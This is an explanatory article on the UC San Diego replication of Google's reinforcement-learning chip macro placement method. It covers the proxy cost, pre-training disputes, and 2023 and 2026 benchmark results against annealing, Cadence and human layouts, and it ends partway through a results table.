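# The UC San Diego replication of Google's reinforcement-learning chip placement

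## Macro placement and Google's 2021 claim

Macro placement is the stage of chip design when engineers decide where a circuit's largest components will go. In June 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning system, which improves by trial and reward, could place macros in under six hours and match or beat human experts. Google did not release everything outsiders needed to check the claim. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the missing parts, compared the method with older ones, and reported in 2023 that the older methods often did better. The Google team called the test unfair, and the two sides have argued over it since.

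### The placement problem

A modern chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and compute units, and designers lay out each block separately. Most of a block's components are standard cells, small logic gates that number in the hundreds of thousands or millions. A block may also have a few hundred macros, which are large pre-designed units, usually memory arrays. A file called the netlist records every component and connection. Engineers fix the macros in place first, and software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space and routes the wires. A badly placed macro makes wires detour around it, and longer wires use more power and deliver signals later.

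There are too many possible layouts to try them all. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) puts the number of ways to arrange 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells above 10^2,500, compared with 10^360 for the board game Go. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can guarantee the best layout of a large block in a practical amount of time.

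Judging even one macro layout is slow because a commercial design tool has to place the standard cells and route the wires before engineers can measure what a chipmaker cares about, which is area, power, routed wire length, and timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that this placement and routing can take up to 72 hours. Engineers express timing as slack, the margin between when a signal arrives and when the circuit needs it. Worst negative slack is the lateness of the latest signal, and total negative slack is the sum of all the lateness in the block.

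Before 2021, a human expert typically worked with such a tool by hand, placing the macros, waiting for the result and adjusting them, over and over for weeks or months. Automatic methods date back to the 1960s. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, sorts them into three families. Partitioning methods cut the netlist and the chip area into ever smaller pieces and solve each piece separately, which is fast, but a poor early cut can ruin the whole layout. Simulated annealing, which became prominent in the 1980s, searches by making random changes. Analytical methods express the quality of a layout as a smooth mathematical function and move the components in directions that improve it. RePlAce, an analytical academic program that Cheng and Kahng co-wrote, treats each component as an electric charge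 proportional to its area, so that crowded components push one another apart. Commercial software could also place macros. Since 2019, the Innovus product from Cadence, a vendor of chip-design tools, has included the Concurrent Macro Placer, which positions macros and standard cells together.

Simulated annealing matters most here because both sides of the later dispute used it as a benchmark. The name comes from metallurgy, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into an orderly crystal. The program starts from a layout and randomly swaps two macros, shifts one to a neighbouring position, or flips one over. It keeps any change that lowers the cost, and it keeps a change that raises the cost with probability exp((old cost − new cost) / t), where t is the "temperature". A change that raises the cost by 0.0001 has a 37% chance of being kept at t = 0.0001, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance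 at t = 0.00001. Lowering t gradually lets the program escape poor arrangements early and settle into a good one later. The method produces good layouts but is slow, and Google's authors argued that it could not scale to modern circuits.

### How Google's method works

Google's system treats placement as a series of moves in a game. It first lays a grid over the block. The grid has at most 128 rows and 128 columns, and averaged about 30 of each in the published experiments. To shrink the problem, the system then uses a partitioning program, hMETIS, to group the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters of closely connected gates.

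Next, a neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first. It takes in the netlist, the positions so far, the macro to be placed, and some facts about the manufacturing process, and outputs a probability for every grid cell. The system rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or push the density above 0.6, picks one of the remaining cells at random according to the probabilities, and centres the macro on it.

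After placing the last macro, the system places the clusters by simulating forces. Each connection acts as a spring whose pull equals its weight times its length, overlapping components repel each other, and the clusters move step by step in the direction of the resulting force. The system then computes the proxy cost of this rough but complete layout, a quick estimate of its quality. The final reward is the negative of that cost, and every earlier move receives zero. A standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the network to make high-reward sequences more likely before the next round.

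The network needs tens of thousands of rounds of training, and the commercial tool takes hours to evaluate a layout, so the reward has to be a proxy that can be computed in milliseconds. In conference slides that diagram the method, Groeneveld guessed that a six-hour run has about 25,000 rounds of roughly a second each. Engineers use the commercial tool only at the end, when they fix the macros in place and have it place the standard cells individually.

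### The proxy cost

The later tests use this formula, with weights that Google's engineers recommended:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

For the wirelength term, the program draws the smallest rectangle around all the points that a wire must join and takes half its perimeter, counted in grid steps: (largest x − smallest x + 1) + (largest y − smallest y + 1). A wire that joins points in columns 2, 5 and 9 and rows 3, 4 and 7 scores 8 + 5 = 13. The program adds up these scores for the whole netlist and scales the total. Density is the area of the components in a grid cell divided by the area of the cell. To estimate congestion, the program sends each wire along a simple fixed path, calculates how much of each cell's horizontal and vertical wiring capacity the wires use, and averages the highest 10% of the values.

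Google published the scores from a run on Ariane, an open-source processor design with 133 macros: wirelength 0.098, density 0.511 and congestion 0.868. The proxy cost is therefore 0.098 + 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.868, or about 0.787, of which wirelength makes up about an eighth.

That share depends heavily on the weights, which differ between Google's documents. The *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both density and congestion. According to conference slides from UC San Diego, the code Google later released used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and a Google engineer suggested 0.5 for both in August 2022. With the *Nature* weights, the same Ariane layout would have a cost of about 0.112, and wirelength would account for 88% of it. In the 2020 preprint, density was a limit that no placement could exceed rather than part of the cost.

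None of these versions includes timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues used wirelength as a stand-in, reasoning that it correlates with both power and timing.

### What pre-training adds

Simulated annealing and RePlAce start from scratch on every block. Google's researchers wanted their system to apply what it learned on one chip to the next, and they presented this as its main advance over all earlier methods.

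Google's researchers began with the simpler task of training a network to predict a layout's reward. They generated 10,000 layouts for this, 2,000 for each of five blocks of the TPU (Google's own AI processor). The network represents each component and connection in a netlist as a list of 32 values that bear on layout quality. They then built this network into the front end of the placement system and trained the system on up to 20 TPU blocks, which took 48 hours. The pre-trained system can lay out an unfamiliar block in under a second. Engineers can also fine-tune it by training it further on that block.

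In the published tests, a system trained from scratch for 24 hours did worse than a pre-trained one fine-tuned for 12 hours. On Ariane, the pre-trained system converged more than 30 hours sooner. Pre-training on 20 blocks gave better results than pre-training on five, and five gave better results than two. These comparisons all use proxy cost, so they show that pre-training speeds up the search for a low proxy cost, but they don't measure its effect on the finished chip. The six hours in the headline claim cover only fine-tuning. Leaving out pre-training time is reasonable for a company that pre-trains once and then lays out dozens of blocks, but less so for someone with a single design.

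### The claim in *Nature*

The 2020 preprint described the layouts as "superhuman or comparable". The *Nature* paper called them "superior or comparable" to human layouts in "all key metrics", and counted area, performance and power among those metrics. The preprint said that humans need weeks to produce a layout. The main text of the *Nature* paper said months, although one of its captions still gives "several weeks". Groeneveld wrote "?!?" beside a figure of six weeks.

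The main evidence comes from five TPU blocks that were not used in pre-training. Each had up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells; Google kept all other details confidential. The human layouts were the production design of the previous TPU. Each pair in the table gives the human figure first and Google's second, and lower figures are better.

| Block | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) |
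|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 1.681 / 1.682 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 0.830 / 0.695 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 0.870 / 0.868 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 0.948 / 0.943 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 1.481 / 1.472 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

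Google's layouts have better worst slack than the human layouts on all five blocks. They reduce area by 16% on Block 2, but the areas differ by less than 1% on the other four. Their total negative slack is worse on three blocks, and by more than 70% on Block 2. Mirhoseini and colleagues treat timing and congestion as constraints, and only area, power and wirelength as quantities to minimise. "Superior or comparable" is a fair summary of the table if one accepts that division, but otherwise "all key metrics" overstates the results.

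The comparison with RePlAce also depended on constraints. RePlAce produced shorter wires on three of the five blocks and ran in under an hour on a single processor. But the authors judged its layouts of Blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable, because later design stages cannot fix a worst slack well above 150 picoseconds or congestion above 1%. They ran RePlAce mostly at its default settings and left its timing-driven mode off.

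Google's researchers ran simulated annealing 80 times with different settings, for 18 hours each, and kept the best result. By their count, annealing used more computing than their own method (2,880 processor-hours against 1,920), yet its layouts averaged 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion, both as proxy estimates. The preprint reports the same two averages from 128 runs per block. None of the baselines was a commercial automatic placer, although Cadence already sold one.

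Even so, it is easy to see why people took the paper for a milestone. Chip layout had resisted full automation for five decades, and the paper described a system that improved with practice. The authors wrote that its layouts had been used in a real TPU. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already presented the work as AI helping to build the hardware that AI runs on, and they added the news of its production use on the day the *Nature* paper appeared. Data Center Dynamics, in *Google uses AI to speed up chip design*, quoted a *Nature* opinion article that called the work "an important achievement" and warned that the expertise "must be shared widely".

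### Circuit Training and its gaps

At first, the *Nature* paper offered the code only "upon reasonable request". In January 2022 Google published Circuit Training, which *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement* (Mirhoseini and Goldie, 2022) introduced as an open-source version of the *Nature* method. AB Open's *Google Research releases Circuit Training* noted that the code had a permissive Apache 2.0 licence and that its examples included a RISC-V processor.

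Outsiders could now read the training code, but they could not repeat the experiment. Google kept the TPU blocks confidential, both the 20 used for pre-training and the five used for testing. The release omitted the simulated-annealing program, so nobody could check how strong that baseline had been. Circuit Training reads a Google format called protocol buffers, but chip designers exchange layouts in two standard formats, LEF and DEF. The release included no converter, so research groups could not feed in their own designs. Google added pre-training scripts only in a later version. The code also differed from the paper in places. According to Cheng and colleagues, the *Nature* method weighs the link between two components by the number of registers (small storage elements) on the path between them, which carries information about timing, while Circuit Training counts only direct connections.

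Two further pieces of Circuit Training were the force-directed placement of the clusters and the calculation of the proxy cost, which is used as the training reward. Both sit inside plc_client, a compiled program that users can run but not inspect. UC San Diego lists them as "blackbox elements" and later reverse-engineered them. When Google later added scripts for clustering the standard cells, these too depended on plc_client, according to documentation from TILOS, a research institute based at UC San Diego.

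## What the San Diego group rebuilt, tested and found in 2023

Kahng, who had reviewed the *Nature* paper for the journal, explained the group's reasons in an open letter to chip designers in mid-2022. In *For the Record*, he wrote that the work "clearly merits further evaluation", but that nobody could fully implement the method from the paper and the released code. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute a claim they cannot rerun, so his group set out to rebuild the missing parts in public and test the method on designs that others could download. Cadence and Synopsys, another vendor of chip-design tools, changed their policies so that researchers could publish the scripts that drive their software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

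### Rebuilding the missing parts

Writing an annealing program and converters from the standard design formats was routine, but reproducing the compiled program plc_client was harder. The group could give it a layout and see the score, so they guessed the formula and corrected it until their own score matched. TILOS AI Institute's *Our Progress*, a dated log of the project, gives a wirelength cost of 0.0501866201 from the group's code for Google's Ariane layout and 0.0501866200 from Google's. Matching the congestion score took longest, until late August 2022. To compute congestion, plc_client routes a wire between two grid cells as an L, splits a wire that joins four or more cells into pairs that all start at its source, and adds the wiring capacity that the macros block.

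Google engineers answered questions throughout, and one of them reviewed the congestion rules with the group. A 2026 placement contest later scored entries with the formula, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, which refers readers to the San Diego documentation for the definitions.

Google's lead authors, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, saw no need to rebuild the two functions. They replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Google had supplied them as compiled programs only for speed, and that a reimplementation might introduce errors. Any such errors would mostly have hurt the annealing program, which used the rebuilt functions. Circuit Training ran on Google's own code, including its script for clustering the standard cells.

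While rebuilding the method, the group also found differences between the paper and the code beyond the proxy-cost weights and the missing register distances. The *Nature* paper describes congestion as an average over the worst 10% of values, but the code uses the worst 5%. The paper puts the clusters of standard cells at the centres of grid cells, while the code lets them sit anywhere. The group considered details like the congestion percentage too small to affect its assessment, but it gave much more weight to its discovery that Circuit Training expects a netlist in which another tool has already placed every component. These differences matter because in March 2022 the *Nature* authors published a correction that named Circuit Training as the code behind their data.

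Two checks with Google engineers suggest that the group ran that code properly. In August 2022 the group trained on the Ariane example that comes with Circuit Training and got a proxy cost of about 0.807, compared with Google's published 0.787. A Google engineer called the result "very close to ours". In October another engineer trained Google's system on the group's own 45-nanometre version of Ariane and got 0.800, compared with San Diego's 0.790. That December Jeff Dean, the senior author of the *Nature* paper, told a machine-learning conference that Kahng's lab had "also reproduced the results".

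Goldie and colleagues later denied that Google had validated the study. They said the engineers had only confirmed that they could train from scratch on one simple case from the quick-start guide, and had raised concerns about computing power and the proxy-cost weights that the group did not address. That describes the August check but omits the October run, which used San Diego's netlist. Still, the agreement proves only that the group had installed and run the released code correctly, not that training from scratch on Ariane is a fair substitute for the procedure in *Nature*.

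### The test

The main comparison used three open-source processor designs. Ariane has 133 macros, all the same size, and about 117,000 other components. BlackParrot, a four-core processor, has 220 macros of six sizes and about 769,000 other components. MemPool Group has 324 macros of four sizes and 2.7 million other components. The group built each design at two process nodes, an open academic 45-nanometre node and a commercial 12-nanometre node from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries, for a total of six test cases.

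To see how much macro placement matters on each design, the group took layouts from Circuit Training and randomly swapped macros of equal size. At 45 nanometres, this lengthened the wires by 15–17% on Ariane and by 31–37% on BlackParrot. Ariane, the only public design in the *Nature* paper, is therefore a fairly weak test of macro placement.

The group compared Circuit Training with five alternatives: simulated annealing, RePlAce, the Cadence macro placer, AutoDMP (a new Nvidia program that places macros and standard cells together and tunes its own settings), and human experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego. They trained Circuit Training separately on each design, without pre-training and with fewer processors than in the *Nature* experiments. Even at 45 nanometres, this took 32 hours on Ariane and 81 hours on MemPool Group, compared with three minutes and two hours for the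 Cadence placer.

The San Diego group used a stronger version of annealing than Google had. Following a manuscript by other researchers at Google, the group added two kinds of random move to the swaps, shifts and flips in the *Nature* version. Some runs also began with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the chip. The group ran 320 annealing programs in parallel for 12.5 hours and kept the layout with the lowest proxy cost. These changes may partly explain why annealing did so much better than it had in *Nature*.

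After each method had placed the macros, the group discarded any positions for the standard cells and ran the same Cadence software on every layout. The software moved the macros to legal positions, laid out the power grid, placed the standard cells, built the clock network, routed the wires and made final repairs. The group then measured wirelength, power and timing. The figures in *Nature* were taken before detailed routing, so San Diego measured layouts that were closer to finished chips. The human layouts had no advantage from being finished with Cadence's software, though Cadence's own placer may have had one.

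Because GlobalFoundries' data is proprietary, the group published only normalised figures at 12 nanometres, which fell short of its own standard of openness. Goldie and colleagues also complained that they had asked for the 45-nanometre netlists more than ten times since February 2024 and never received them.

### The results

Both programs minimised proxy cost, and annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Circuit Training in four of the six cases. Circuit Training did better in the other two, and clearly so on MemPool Group at 12 nanometres, with 0.994 against 1.196. Annealing also had shorter routed wires in five of the six cases. Circuit Training did better on timing, which neither program measured. Its total negative slack was better in four cases, worse in one, and equal to annealing's on BlackParrot at 12 nanometres.

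Circuit Training also did slightly better than RePlAce, which the group counted as a confirmation of the *Nature* paper. That result depends on how one scores the two of six cases in which RePlAce produced no layout. RePlAce had shorter wires than Circuit Training in three of the four cases it completed.

The gap was widest on BlackParrot, where Circuit Training's layout needed 36,845 mm of routed wire at 45 nanometres. Annealing needed 30,927 mm (16% less), the human expert 25,916 mm (30% less) and the Cadence placer 23,144 mm (37% less). In the table, lower figures are better, and the slack columns give the size of the delay. The human and Cadence layouts were better than Circuit Training's on every measure for both larger designs.

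| Design at 45 nm | Method | Routed wirelength (mm) | Power (mW) | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot | Circuit Training | 36,845 | 4,627 | 185 | 1,040.8 |
| BlackParrot | Human | 25,916 | 4,470 | 97 | 321.9 |
| BlackParrot | Cadence | 23,144 | 4,429 | 144 | 356.2 |
| MemPool Group | Circuit Training | 123,330 | 2,761 | 69 | 119.3 |
| MemPool Group | Human | 107,598 | 2,640 | 49 | 11.9 |
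| MemPool Group | Cadence | 102,907 | 2,587 | 20 | 1.0 |

At 12 nanometres the human layouts again had shorter wires, by 36% on BlackParrot and 11% on MemPool Group. The results on Ariane were closer. In a September 2022 run at 45 nanometres, Circuit Training's layout had 57 ns of total negative slack and the Cadence placer's had 197 ns, although Cadence's wires were 17% shorter. An engineer who cared most about timing could reasonably have preferred Circuit Training's layout.

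The group also ran 17 academic benchmarks from 2004, which other researchers had used for years. These lack the data for full routing, so the group compared proxy cost and estimated wirelength. Annealing beat Circuit Training on proxy cost in all 17 and on wirelength in 16, and RePlAce beat both in nearly every comparison. The group also varied the weights in the proxy cost on two of these designs, and annealing still won. The benchmarks are much older than the chips Google designed its method for, so they are weaker evidence than the six newer cases.

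### Did Circuit Training need a commercial placement?

The *Nature* paper does not mention that the netlist's components already have positions when the learning system receives it. The group learned this in spring 2022, and the log describes it as "very unexpected". In San Diego's tests, the positions came from Cadence's tools. If the learning system was somehow using them, the commercial software it was supposed to beat deserved part of the credit for its layouts.

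The group tested the effect of the initial placement on Ariane at 45 nanometres by giving Circuit Training starting positions with every component stacked on a single point. The final wires were 7.2% longer than with Cadence's positions when the stack was in the lower-left corner, 8.2% longer when it was in the upper-right corner and 10.3% longer when it was near the centre. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the initial placement was an important part of the method.

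Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived. They pointed out that the neural network never receives the initial positions. The positions matter only in a preparatory step that evens out the clusters of standard cells formed by hMETIS. The step breaks up clusters that spread over too much of the chip and merges very small ones into their neighbours. If every cell sits on the same point, the clusters have no spread and no distinct neighbours, so they come out badly. Google's team instead skipped the step and set hMETIS to make its clusters more equal in size. On one block of a later TPU, wirelength was 5,176 with the initial placement and 5,133 without it. Total negative slack got slightly worse, from 2.466 to 2.583.

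The San Diego group had already run nearly the same experiment in September 2022, when it had hMETIS produce the same number of clusters without using any positions and skipped the evening-out step. The final wires totaled 4,304 mm, against 4,296 mm with Cadence's placement, a difference of 0.2%. According to the TILOS AI Institute log, leaving out the coordinates "does not affect results by much". The conclusion of the 2023 paper includes only the loss of up to 10%.

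Some of that loss may also be due to chance. When the group took the initial positions from a different Cadence tool, the wires totaled 4,591 mm, almost as long as with everything piled in the lower-left corner (4,607 mm). In six repeated runs on Ariane with a faster clock, the shortest and longest wire totals differed by nearly 9%. The effect did not recur in the 2026 retest, which used newer code and longer training.

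Google has the stronger case in this dispute. Bad initial positions can harm the clustering, but the method works about as well with none, so the quality of its layouts does not depend on a commercial placement. The criticism of the paper still holds, because Goldie and colleagues confirm that Google used an initial placement in the *Nature* experiments, and readers could not have known this from the paper.

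### Proxy cost and the finished chip

Google's method works only if a lower proxy cost leads to a better chip. To check this, the group collected about 40 Ariane layouts with proxy costs below 0.9 from four training runs. They picked 15 spread evenly over that range of proxy costs and took each through to final routing.

They then computed a rank correlation between proxy cost and each final result. It equals the number of pairs of layouts in which the one with the lower proxy cost also has the better result, minus the number in which it has the worse one, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a random ordering would give 0 on average. Fifteen layouts form 105 pairs. For wirelength, 66 pairs agreed and 39 disagreed, so the correlation was (66 − 39) / 105 = 0.257. It was 0.200 for worst slack, 0.048 for both power and total negative slack, and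 −0.010 for standard-cell area. Even the wirelength correlation is weak evidence, because if proxy cost and wirelength were unrelated, 15 layouts would still give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the correlations were positive for everything except area, which they treat as a fixed constraint. They added that machine learning often relies on weak proxies, as when language models learn by predicting the next word, which is a noisy guide to whether an answer is useful. They also objected that the study covered one design at an old process node, where the weights for density and congestion probably need adjusting. Finally, they said that the study left out, without explanation, every layout with a proxy cost above 0.9, and that this cutoff excluded most of the results in the San Diego group's own main table.

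The complaint about the cutoff is sound. The 15 layouts had proxy costs between 0.829 and 0.896, a range of only about 8%. Restricting a sample to good layouts weakens a correlation, because the layouts differ less while the random variation in the final result stays the same. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts much less about who is best among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The correlation over all possible layouts, including terrible ones, is surely higher than 0.257. Late in training, however, the system has to choose among layouts that are all fairly good, so the correlation within a narrow range is the relevant one for that choice.

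Another experiment in the log avoids the cutoff. Circuit Training includes an optional clean-up step called coordinate descent, which adjusts the macros after training. The group applied it to six finished Ariane layouts. The average proxy cost fell by 13%, from 0.842 to 0.735, but the routed wires became only 0.7% shorter on average. Total negative slack improved in four layouts and got worse in two.

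The retest repeated the correlation study with 30 layouts. The correlation between proxy cost and wirelength rose to 0.402, which is too strong to be explained by chance. The layout with the lower proxy cost had the shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For total negative slack, which the proxy cost leaves out, the correlation was only 0.090. The layout with the lower proxy cost had the better slack in about 55% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

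The proxy looks even worse when layouts from different methods are compared. In the retest, Cheng and colleagues scored the human layout of BlackParrot at 1.263, the highest proxy cost of any method on that design at 45 nanometres. The annealing layout scored 0.878, the lowest, yet it had 12% more routed wire than the human layout. Both had a wirelength score of 0.054, so the whole difference in proxy cost came from density and congestion. This supports Google's point about the weights, because the formula penalised the human layout for crowding that the 45-nanometre process could evidently handle. The group had used the weights that a Google engineer recommended, but weights recommended for Google's own chips may not suit an older process.

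Goldie and colleagues also cited Nvidia's AutoDMP, whose developers used similar proxy costs and found that they did correlate with final results. But according to NVIDIA's *AutoDMP Optimizes Macro Placement for Chip Design with AI and GPUs*, the program uses proxy costs only to find promising layouts, then runs a selection of them through a commercial tool and drops the poor ones early. A proxy can be good enough to produce a shortlist but still fail to identify the best layout on it.

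## Google's objections to the test, and the larger study that answered them

Google's main objection to the 2023 study is that the San Diego group never ran the method described in *Nature*. Goldie and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that the group had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power and stopped training too early. They also criticized the study for using older process nodes and comparing the method with closed commercial software, and pointed out that the paper was invited and had not been peer-reviewed.

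Cheng and colleagues answered with the peer-reviewed retest, using Google's code from February 2025, two and a half years newer than the version in their first study. They trained a model from scratch, fine-tuned the pre-trained AlphaChip model that Google had released in August 2024, and fine-tuned models they had pre-trained themselves. They built Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group at 7 nanometres as well as 45 and 12, making nine cases, and added Google's own version of Ariane.

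### Pre-training

Mirhoseini and Goldie had already raised this objection in March 2023, in a statement reported by The Register (2023). They argued that a system that learns from experience will naturally do worse without it. In 2024 they compared the San Diego test to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. Their best evidence was a figure in the *Nature* paper showing that, on Ariane, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six.

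According to Communications of the ACM, the San Diego group replied that it could not have repeated Google's pre-training without the confidential TPU blocks and the missing scripts. Goldie and colleagues countered that pre-training only means running the code on several blocks, which the code had always supported. They are right about the code, but outsiders still don't have 20 industrial blocks to run it on.

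The group also found support in Google's own instructions for the Ariane example, which in January 2022 described results from training from scratch as "comparable or better" than the paper's results with pre-training. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* figure, since pre-training could save time without improving the final layout. But the statement covers only Ariane, and the retest showed that Ariane is a poor guide to the effect of pre-training.

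On Ariane, starting from Google's pre-trained model shortened the routed wires by at most 2% compared with training from scratch. On BlackParrot it shortened them by 16% at 12 nanometres, 22% at 7 and 31% at 45, where total wire length fell from 47,786 mm to 33,166 mm. Some of the 31% may be luck, because the 2023 run from scratch produced a layout with only 36,845 mm of wire, using older code and half the training. Still, Google was right that leaving out pre-training could put its method at a real disadvantage. Even with pre-training, the BlackParrot layout at 45 nanometres had 28% more wire than the human expert's.

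The San Diego group also did its own pre-training, with worse results. Following advice from Google researchers, it made seven variants of Ariane by flipping the design or shifting its external connections along the edge by 3% of a side. It trained on these variants and then fine-tuned on the original. These models had a higher proxy cost than Google's model at all three nodes, and at 12 nanometres they did worse than training from scratch (0.736 against 0.704). They also took about as long to reach a good layout as the system trained from scratch, whereas the Google researchers had reported a fivefold speedup.

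Larger attempts at pre-training sometimes failed. On MemPool Group at 45 nanometres, pre-training converged with three or four variants of the design but diverged with five or seven. At 12 nanometres, all five attempts diverged. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether more computing power or more iterations would have helped. Variants of one design are also a weak substitute for 20 different blocks, so these failures are little evidence of how well Google's own pre-training worked. They do show that Google's published recipe is not yet enough for outsiders to repeat the pre-training at scale.

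### Computing power and training time

Google's system uses many parallel processes, called collectors, to try out placements and send the results to the graphics processors (GPUs) that train the network. The 2023 study used 26 collectors and eight GPUs, compared with 512 and 16 in the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues supported this objection with a 2022 experiment by Yue, Songhori and other Google researchers, in which more GPUs led to faster training and better layouts. However, that experiment used at most eight GPUs, so it does not show that 16 are better than eight.

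Cheng and colleagues relied on the same 2022 work, which attributed the advantage of eight GPUs mainly to letting the network learn from 1,024 examples at a time. Both *Nature* and the retest used that number. The 2022 work also described extra collectors as a way to speed up training, with diminishing returns. The retest kept eight GPUs and raised the number of collectors to 256. With this setup, training was slower than Google's, at about 0.9 steps per second on Ariane compared with 2.3 in a log that Google had posted.

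The best check on this setup is Google's Ariane file, for which Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787. The San Diego group got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained model. A lack of hardware is therefore unlikely to explain the results on that design, although the group did not try 512 collectors on the larger designs.

Google had better evidence that the 2023 study stopped training too early. Goldie and colleagues examined the training curves the UC San Diego group had posted for four of its six cases. Two were still improving when training stopped, at 160,000 and 250,000 steps. The other two had jumped to a worse level partway through and had not settled. The UC San Diego group answered that it had followed Google's instructions, which suggested 200 iterations for Ariane and never mentioned training until convergence.

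According to the TILOS AI Institute log, the group then tripled the training to 600 iterations on its three 45-nanometre designs, still using the 2022 code. MemPool Group's proxy cost did not change. Ariane's improved, but its final chip metrics did not improve significantly. BlackParrot's routed wirelength fell from 36,845 mm to 30,929 mm, almost the same as the 30,927 mm from annealing in the 2023 study. According to the log, longer training did not change the comparison with annealing, but it clearly did for BlackParrot's wirelength. The human and Cadence layouts were still much better.

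In the retest, the group allowed up to 400 iterations and kept the best layout from any point in the run. If training on BlackParrot or MemPool Group failed to converge, it tried up to two more times before recording a failure. These repeats were necessary because Google's system is unpredictable. On Ariane at 12 nanometres, one run converged and another diverged on the same machine with the same settings and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

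### Older process nodes

Google developed its method for chips at 7 nanometres and below. Goldie and colleagues explained that manufacturers of such chips often need several masks to print a single layer, so routing problems appear at lower densities than on older chips. They therefore thought the proxy-cost weights probably needed adjusting for older chips.

The San Diego group rebuilt its three designs with ASAP7, an open 7-nanometre design kit from Arizona State University and Arm. It also converted Google's Ariane into the standard formats. A label in the Ariane file contains "tsmc7", and the cell height matches that of the manufacturer TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The group then joined copies of this design to make versions with 266 and 532 macros, because Google had said its method was used in production on blocks with more than 500.

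ASAP7 allows full routing and timing analysis, but it is an academic kit rather than a manufacturer's process. Google's Ariane file lacks the timing and layout data for full routing, so the group could compare only proxy cost and the estimated wirelength after placing the standard cells. The retest therefore has no final power or timing results from a commercial 7-nanometre process, and no results at all on Google's TPU blocks. The group also kept the density and congestion weights at 0.5 on every node, so it did not test whether other weights would have helped at 45 or 12 nanometres.

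### The Cadence placer

Goldie and colleagues considered it unreasonable to compare their method with proprietary software released years later, which might have built on their work. The 2023 study did use a later version, Innovus 21.1, but Cadence had offered its macro placer since 2019. Google itself had compared its method with two commercial placers in an internal test in May 2020.

For the retest, the group placed Ariane's macros at 7 nanometres with Cadence's Innovus 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 and finished all three layouts with the same software. Their routed wirelengths were 880, 885 and 844 mm, compared with 1,015 mm for pre-trained AlphaChip. Even the layout from the 2019 version, which predates Google's first preprint, had 13% less wire than AlphaChip's. AlphaChip had the best timing, with a total negative slack of 105 ns compared with 129 to 197 ns for the Innovus layouts.

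Cadence's algorithm is still secret, so nobody outside the company can say why it does well. This secrecy would be a serious flaw in a scientific explanation, but it matters less in a benchmark because anyone with a licence can run the group's published scripts and check the result.

### A stronger annealing program

Cheng and colleagues also improved the annealing baseline. In 2023 they had run 320 annealing programs independently. This time they ran 80, and nine times during each run they copied the eight layouts with the lowest proxy cost across all 80 programs, which then continued separately. This kept the programs from spending time on poor layouts. The technique, called "go with the winners", dates from 1994, so Google's researchers could have used it too.

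Ariane has 133 macros, and each program ran 18,000 iterations with 20 random changes per macro, or about 48 million changes per program. The group calculated costs with its own code during the search but used Google's compiled program for the final score.

With the same seed, the new annealing program gives the same layout every time, even on different processors. The UCSD VLSI CAD Laboratory released it in March 2025, along with running instructions and the group's AlphaChip settings. Cheng and colleagues thank a reviewer and other researchers for independently replicating the annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims in a journal or conference. Google's authors do not appear to have published a reply to the retest.

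### Results

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost of any method in all six cases on Ariane and BlackParrot, and Google's system had the lowest in the three on MemPool Group. Annealing's routed wires were also shorter than pre-trained AlphaChip's in seven of the nine cases and about 2% longer in the other two.

AlphaChip did better on timing. Cheng and colleagues write that the pre-trained model had better total negative slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, but their table shows five at most. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, annealing's total negative slack was 3,013 ns, about twice AlphaChip's 1,487 ns. Both were much worse than the human layout's 322 ns.

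On the larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, the human experts' layouts were better than pre-trained AlphaChip's on every final chip metric in five of six cases. In the sixth, MemPool Group at 45 nanometres, the human layout was worse only on standard-cell area, by 0.05%. AlphaChip did better on Ariane, where its wires were shorter than the human layout's at both 7 and 12 nanometres, although its timing was worse.

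The results on Google's own Ariane file are harder for Google to dismiss, because Google chose the design and the process. The table lists the proxy cost first, then the estimated wirelength in millimetres.

| Method | 133 macros | 266 macros | 532 macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 0.772 / 958 | 0.876 / 2,911 | diverged |
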